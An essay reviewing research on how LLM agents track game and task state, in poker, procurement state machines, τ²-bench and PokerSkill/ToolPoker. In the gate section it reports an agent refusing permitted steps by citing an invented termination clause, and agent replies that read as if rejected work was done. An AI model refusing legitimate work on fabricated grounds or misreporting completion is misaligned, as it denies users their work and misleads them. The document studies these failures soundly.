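Poker agents can have the same trouble with notes about their opponents. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play each other for 100 hands at a time and let some of them keep notes between hands. Of 56 labels the agents gave their opponents, such as "aggressive", 31 (55.4 per cent) were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the rest of the table, a rate not distinguishable from guessing.

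The agents still seem to have acted on the labels. After writing one, they changed their play against that opponent about twice as much as agents without notes did at arbitrary points, although one of the tests for a change was not significant. All the players were copies of the same model, so there may have been few real differences between them to find. A wrong label is a judgement error, since an opponent's style is concealed. But once the label is in the notes, the agent may treat it as established, just as it may a wrong pot size.

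### Keeping notes that can be corrected

Nobody has tested a full set of rules for notes in poker, but these failures suggest several. The first is to leave out anything the game engine can print. Notes about the pot, the stacks or the cards give the agent a second version of a fact it already has, and the second version can be wrong. Lin and Hou's agents sensibly got the current state from the game server and used their notes for opponents.

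Each note should also state when it was true and what the agent observed, separately from what it inferred. One of the island agents compared two throws made under different conditions and concluded that a ring flew further because of its aerodynamic shape. The simulation has no aerodynamics. If the notes had kept the measurements apart from the explanation, the agent could have rejected the explanation later without losing the data. A poker agent that writes "this opponent gives up against large bets" has kept only the conclusion. A better entry would be:

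```
Observed, hand 41, river: opponent folded to a bet of 3,000 into 4,000.
Guess: folds too often to large river bets. Evidence: one hand.
Check again: after five more large river bets.
```

The last line matters most for notes that discourage an action. If an agent decides never to bluff an opponent, it won't find out whether that opponent has started folding. Such notes need an expiry date, or an occasional test if the test risks little.

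Checking the notes for contradictions helps, but it can miss a wrong belief that is consistent with the rest of the notes, like the misread raise in the hand traced earlier. *Beyond Memory* (2026) reports that writing out an agent's beliefs was not enough for reliable decisions in long tasks. Its method adds consistency checks and a way to recover when the agent is stuck in a false belief. This improved results on four benchmarks with three models, but used more tokens.

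A safer method is to rebuild the notes from the record at regular intervals instead of editing the old ones. Grok-3-mini could not do this in Mycroft, because its prompt contained only the latest moves. In poker, the engine has every completed hand, so ordinary code can count how often an opponent folded to a large river bet and print that count with the pot and the stacks. The agent then has to write down only its interpretation, which it can check against the updated count before each decision.

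## Keeping the state in software that directs or restricts the agent

A verified state summary gives the agent correct facts, but the agent can still ignore them. In one of the Hanabi games, a model wrote that the next yellow card should be a 3 and then played the 5. A stronger fix is to give the software more control by having a program hold the state and change it only when there is proof that something happened. The program can then display the state, use it to instruct the agent, or reject actions that contradict it.

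*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared these uses of the same state. Its tasks are purchasing projects, which require bookkeeping similar to that of a poker hand because each event changes what the agent may do next.

### A project as a state machine

In each test episode, the agent receives a project plan with steps such as choosing a supplier, signing the contract and placing the order. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asks for the steps out of order, cancels one and changes what some others depend on. The agent should carry out each step once, when the user asks for it and its prerequisites are complete. It should repeat a finished step only if the user explicitly orders a redo.

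Zhang and colleagues write the state of the project as

G = (V, E, σ, α),

where V is the set of steps, E records which steps require which others, σ gives the status of each step, and α contains the finished steps that the user has ordered again. The status follows by rule. A step is cancelled if the user cancelled it, done if the program has confirmed that the agent carried it out, blocked if a prerequisite is unfinished, and otherwise open. It is a derived fact, like the pot in a poker hand.

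Every request has a new work-order number, and every step has a completion code that appears only in the plan. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line containing both, which serves as a receipt. The program marks a step as done only when it finds a valid receipt, so an agent can't complete a step by claiming in prose that it did.

The researchers tested four conditions with the same plans and user messages:

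- **Transcript:** The agent has only the plan and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** Each user message ends with the exact status of every step.
- **Directive:** The program works out which step the user means and adds one line about it, such as an instruction to carry it out or not to redo it.
- **Gate:** The program adds the same line and also refuses to record an action that contradicts the state.

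The checklist comes from the software that generated the episode, so it is always right. For the directive and the gate, the agent's own model has to convert the plan into a state machine and match each message to a step, which introduces some errors. Ordinary code scores each episode and counts it as a success only if the agent handles every step correctly.

### The trap turn

In one episode, the agent obtained an insurance certificate at turn 15. At turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work-order number, but did not tell it to redo the work. The agent should have confirmed that the work was already done.

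With only the transcript, Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, repeated the step. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" but still repeated it. With the directive, it confirmed the earlier work and did nothing more. It also avoided the mistake in the gate condition, where the instruction was enough and the gate had nothing to block.

To find out why the model repeats steps, Zhang and colleagues collected 248 turns from the transcript condition in which it had repeated one. They changed one thing at a time and sampled eight new replies to each turn.

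| Change | Replies that repeated the step |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Checklist added to the user's message | 10% |
| Checklist added to the standing instructions at the start | 21% |
| Instruction not to redo the step added to the user's message | 1% |
| The same instruction added to the standing instructions | 9% |
| Agent's earlier receipt rewritten as ordinary prose | 36% |
| Agent's earlier reply deleted | 79% |

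The model relied heavily on its own earlier receipt to recognize that a step was done. When it repeated a step, it usually checked the prerequisites, found them complete and went ahead without considering whether the work was still needed. In 42 of 52 repeats in one set of replies, it never mentioned that the step was already done. The checklist's position also mattered, as it had no effect at the start of the prompt.

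A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, repeated the step 47 per cent of the time, and the checklist didn't help. In one set of replies, it repeated the step 103 times, and in 58 of those it wrote that the step was done before writing the receipt line anyway. When the researchers replaced the written line with a real tool call, the rate fell to 2 per cent. Most of the repeats therefore seem to come from the text format, and the figures below overstate how often the model would repeat work in practice.

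### Displaying, instructing and refusing

The table gives the share of successful episodes for plans with ten steps, based on 128 episodes for each figure.

| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directive | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Gate | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Without reasoning, both models improved most when a directive replaced the checklist. The directive contains less information than the checklist, but it applies that information to the current request. In a second set of episodes, about software releases, the checklist did no better than the transcript (0.44 against 0.48), while the directive reached 0.78 and the gate 0.93.

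The gate's lead over the directive is less certain for Qwen3-235B. The main scoring counts a receipt line as an action even if the model writes it while declining to act. When Zhang and colleagues counted such replies as refusals, the gate's lead was no longer statistically significant.

Reasoning before each reply more than doubled the model's success when it worked from the transcript. The remaining differences between neighbouring conditions were not significant. On larger plans, reasoning also helped the model use the checklist, which raised success from 0.63 to 0.88. Alibaba released the reasoning and non-reasoning versions as separate models, so some of the improvement may come from other differences in training.

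A capable model may need no extra software if the rules are clear. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes with the transcript alone. When the researchers added a sentence to the plan saying that each step is performed once, the model succeeded in all 32.

The researchers also had Qwen3-235B keep its own ledger by writing status lines in its replies. The program displayed these lines again at every turn without checking them. The success rate was 0.70 on the ten-step plans and 0.79 on the larger ones, compared with 0.55 and 0.59 for the exact checklist. The ledger was added to the full transcript, whereas the Hanabi notes replaced part of the record, which may explain why o4-mini did worse with its own notes than with a list of the hints. Writing the ledger may also have made the model check each step's status, and the trap-turn experiment suggests that it pays more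 attention to its own records.

Memory systems that retrieve selected past messages did far worse when they replaced the transcript. They succeeded in at most 2 of 128 episodes, mostly because the agent left out required work. A search for messages resembling the current request doesn't reliably find everything that determines whether a step is still open.

### What the gate's score measures

Zhang and colleagues also ran a simple program that kept no record and tried to carry out every request. With the gate in place, it succeeded in 100 per cent of episodes using the exact plan and 99 per cent using the plan that the model had converted. The program did not need to track which requests were valid, because the gate refused any request for a step that was finished, blocked or cancelled.

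The gate's score therefore measures the accuracy of the software's state and is little evidence of the agent's. This is why Qwen3-235B and the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B both scored 0.98. Similarly, a poker agent that acts at random will play legally behind a legal-move check, even though it doesn't know what cards it holds.

A gate that blocks wrong actions doesn't ensure that the agent takes the right ones. Across 1,280 episodes with the gate, Qwen3-235B failed to carry out 68 steps that it should have. In 35 cases, the software wrongly treated the step as blocked. In 17, the agent refused an instruction to go ahead, and in nine of those it cited an invented clause under which the project had been terminated. In the other 16, the code or work-order number was wrong.

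Errors in the software's state are damaging because the agent can't override them. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the state, an average of 0.8 errors per episode lowered success from 0.98 to 0.72, and an average of 1.9 lowered it to 0.41.

In practice, errors are more likely to come from matching messages to steps. The researchers had another model reword the user's requests, so that "place the main equipment order" might become "the major equipment acquisition". The matching program then chose the wrong step for about 2 per cent of requests.

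| Condition | Original wording | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Checklist | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Directive | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Gate | 1.00 | 0.78 |

A 2 per cent error rate caused losses this large because each episode contained about 19 such requests and a single mistake spoiled the episode. The agent could usually interpret the new wording, but it followed the program when the program wrongly reported that the step was done. The agent did no better with the directive than with the checklist.

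The agent's replies can also mislead the user after a refusal. When the gate rejected an action by Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 replies still read as if the work was done, because the agent learned of the rejection only on the next turn. In a second test, telling the agent immediately and asking for a new reply fixed the problem in all 89 cases without lowering success.

Total token use was no higher with the gate than with the transcript, even counting the calls that matched messages to steps, because the gate's shorter replies kept later prompts short. The checklist used 34 per cent more tokens because each turn added a new copy to the conversation.

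### Where refusing helps and where it hurts

Zhang and colleagues also tested the gate on the simulated airline in τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, where it refused booking changes that the airline's rules forbade. Qwen3-235B's success rose from 0.39 to 0.54, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.04 to 0.26 for the gain. The share of conversations in which the model made a wrongful change fell from 54 to 35 per cent. The gate let through no change that broke the rules, so the rules must have permitted the remaining wrongful changes.

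The gain may have come mainly from giving the agent the facts rather than from refusal. Success reached 0.52 when the software only displayed the relevant state, and 0.49 when it gave a warning that the agent could override. The interval for the gain is so wide that the small differences between these results and the result with refusal could be due to chance.

The gate made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which seldom attempted a forbidden change. It could have caught a mistake in only 3.5 per cent of that model's conversations. A builder should therefore count how often an agent breaks a checkable rule before adding software to enforce it.

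Refusal made results worse on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent remembers to do something when a cue appears, such as passing on a message when a certain topic comes up. Software can store the intention exactly, but it has to judge whether the text contains the cue. Qwen3-235B scored 0.77 when it saw the stored intentions and 0.70 to 0.72 with the refusal gates.

For Qwen3.6-35B, displaying the intentions raised the score from 0.63 to 0.72, while a gate that enforced the software's judgement lowered it to 0.55. That gate rejected about 22 of the agent's choices in each run, 17 of which were correct.

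### Expert advice and restricted options in poker

Li and colleagues built PokerSkill, a poker agent that combines all three uses of software. Before each decision, a program reads the state from the game engine and labels the strength of the hand, the kind of board, the pattern of betting and the size of the stacks relative to the pot. It then retrieves the advice poker experts wrote for that combination of labels and gives the model a short list of options.

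Some options disappear because of a running budget. Each type of hand starts with an allowance for betting and another for calling, and larger bets use up more of it:

remaining budget = starting budget − total weight of the bets so far.

In an ordinary pot, a player who has paired the highest card on the board and has the best possible side card starts with a betting budget of 3. A bet of half the pot on the flop uses roughly 0.85 of that budget, and a bet of three-quarters of the pot on the turn uses about 1, which leaves roughly 1.15 for the river. The subtraction is exact, but the starting budgets and the weight assigned to each bet are expert judgements.

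In a printed example, GPT-5.5 held the five and four of clubs on a flop of the seven of spades, six of hearts and jack of clubs. The program labelled this a strong draw, since any three or eight would complete a straight. The rules allowed a check or a bet of 1 to 191 big blinds, but the only recommended option was a bet of a quarter of the pot. The prompt also told the model to treat the budget as binding. GPT-5.5 bet 5 big blinds into a pot of 18, a choice the program had largely determined.

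The table gives the luck-adjusted results against GTO Wizard's program in bb/100. In the paper's unit, thousandths of a big blind per hand, GPT-5.5 improved from −132 to −57 and Claude Opus 4.6 from −204 to −80.

| Agent | Plain prompt | PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| Rules with no language model | – | −13.2 |

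The gain can't be attributed to correct facts alone, because PokerSkill also supplies expert strategy and removes bad options. In the only test that separates these parts, a program with no language model always took the first option on PokerSkill's list. It lost 13.2 bb/100, the same as GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt.

GPT-5.5 therefore added about 7.5 bb/100 to the rules by choosing among the options. Part of that gap may arise because the program chose crudely from an unranked list, and a better selection rule might have narrowed it. The benefit is less clear for the Claude models. PokerSkill describes its margins as one standard error in the results table, which would mean that neither Claude model differs significantly from the rules alone. An appendix calls them 95 per cent intervals, which would make the difference significant for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7.

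Measuring the value of correct facts on their own would require two more versions of the prompt. One would add the engine's description of the hand and the board to the plain prompt. The other would also add the expert advice, but leave every legal action available. Comparing these with the two existing versions would show how much the facts, the advice and the restrictions each contribute.

Li and colleagues examined the hands in which PokerSkill still lost heavily and found poor bet sizes, misleading advice for hands near the border between two categories, and bets that made sense individually but not as a plan for the whole hand. All three are problems of judgement or strategy, as one would expect if the software had removed most state-tracking errors. However, the paper does not count misread cards with or without PokerSkill.

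### Checking moves and checking facts

PokerSkill also checks each reply before passing it to the game. If the action is illegal or the bet is outside the limits, the program substitutes the most cautious listed option. This happened in fewer than 0.1 per cent of hands.

A legal-move check takes little effort and is worth having. It would catch an attempt to call when there is no bet, or a raise larger than the player's stack. But it would have missed every suit mistake in the GTO Wizard benchmark, because a player can legally bet with any two cards.

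A builder could add a check on the agent's facts. The agent would fill in labelled fields for its cards, the board, the pot and the amount to call, and then give its action. If a field differed from the engine's record, the program would return the correct value and require a new decision before any chips moved. The program would have returned a correction showing that GPT-5.3's ace and six were of different suits, and GPT-5.3 would have had to reconsider its raise.

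The fields should have a fixed format, because extracting claims from free text would bring back the matching errors that harmed Zhang and colleagues' gates. Even then, an agent might copy the correct cards into the fields and reason from different ones. Occasionally comparing the fields with the agent's written reasoning would show how often this happens.

### Training a model or giving it a solver

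*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports two attempts to improve a model's poker. The researchers first trained the model, then built ToolPoker, which lets the model consult a solver. They tested both in Leduc hold'em and limit hold'em, a version of the full game with fixed bet sizes. GPT-4.1-mini rated the factual accuracy of each model's reasoning from 0 to 2.

| Model | Leduc hold'em | Limit hold'em |
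|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| o4-mini | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.73 | 1.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ToolPoker | 1.95 | 1.92 |

The judge also marked down wrong estimates of hand strength and winning chances, so these ratings don't measure state tracking alone. Each untrained model's score comes from only 20 replies, and in one row GPT-4.1-mini judged its own reasoning.

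In training, the model first imitated about 5,000 examples that paired a solver's actions with explanations written by another model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for actions that the solver rated above the alternatives. In Leduc hold'em, the model learned to reason in the style of an expert but became only slightly more accurate about facts. Its rating for principled reasoning, as opposed to rules of thumb, rose from 0.95 to 1.93, while its rating for factual accuracy rose from 0.86 to 1.06.

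Its play improved but remained poor. Against four conventional poker programs in Leduc hold'em, the untrained model lost an average of 73.0 chips per 100 games and the trained one lost 40.5. With reinforcement learning but no imitation stage, it lost about 59. When the researchers kept the imitation stage but rewarded the model only for results in games against itself, it lost about 112, more than the untrained model.

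With ToolPoker, the same model writes a query describing the hand, and a single program returns the solver's recommended action, the chances of winning and the hands each player might hold. The model won an average of 6.8 chips with this setup. In limit hold'em, its average went from a loss of 121.6 chips to a gain of 45.0. A version that required the model to call several separate tools gained only 0.5 chips in Leduc hold'em and scored 1.65 for factual accuracy.

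ToolPoker still lost 3 chips per 100 games to the solver-based opponent in Leduc hold'em and 5 in limit hold'em. The researchers attribute these losses to occasional errors in using the solver. Luck is an equally good explanation, because up to 14 chips can change hands in a single game of Leduc hold'em.

### Filling in the solver's query

ToolPoker sometimes sent the solver the wrong cards. A solver that receives the wrong cards returns good advice for a different hand, and the agent then has precise figures to support its mistake. ToolPoker also sometimes received a correct recommendation but chose another action. The researchers don't report how often either error happened.

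The training may have encouraged such errors. In a printed training example, each player has put 10 chips into the pot, but the query gives 6 for each. The query lists raising, folding and checking as the legal actions, yet the example ends with a call. Part of the reward also depended on the share of solver calls that ran successfully, and a solver call with the wrong cards can still run. The reward for matching the correct action would penalise a wrong query only when it changed the model's choice.

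The researchers suggest adding rewards for accurate queries and for following the solver's output. A simpler remedy for the queries is to have the game engine fill them in:

```
state = engine.current_state()

advice = solver(
    cards   = state.own_cards,
    board   = state.board,
    history = state.betting_history,
    pot     = state.pot,
    to_call = state.amount_to_call,
    stacks  = state.stacks,
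    legal   = state.legal_actions
)
```

The model can still choose when to call the solver, but the software fills in the facts in the query. In the hand traced earlier, the solver would receive a pot of 7,200 and an amount to call of 2,400 even if the agent had lost track of the call on the flop. The solver's reply should repeat the cards and the pot so that the agent has the correct facts alongside the advice. The same method works for any tool whose inputs the software already holds, such as an order number or an account balance.

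To handle errors after the query, the program could ask the agent to reconsider whenever its action differs from the solver's recommendation, or it could play the recommended action itself. In the second case, the language model contributes only the explanation, and the results measure the solver's skill, just as the gate's score measured the accuracy of its state. Playing the solver's action would suit someone who wants a strong poker player, but a researcher who wants to know how well the model plays should have the engine supply the facts and let the model decide.

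Even with a correct query, the solver's estimates are only as good as its assumptions about how the opponent plays.

### Choosing how much control to give the software

The choice depends on how much of the decision the software can settle exactly, and on how often the agent gets that part wrong.

| Situation | Examples | What the software should do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state is fully computable | The agent's cards, the pot, legal actions, finished steps | Print the facts, fill in tool queries, refuse actions that contradict the state and tell the agent at once | A software bug affects every decision |
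| The state is partly computable | A reworded request that may refer to a finished step; a claim about the hand in free text | Display the exact part, give instructions only when the match is clear, and otherwise ask | A wrong match produces a confident wrong instruction |
| The decision is a matter of judgement | The opponent's likely cards, whether to bluff, whether a cue has appeared | Display the facts and offer advice, and restrict the options only if tests show that the restriction improves results | The software overrules a better judgement by the agent |
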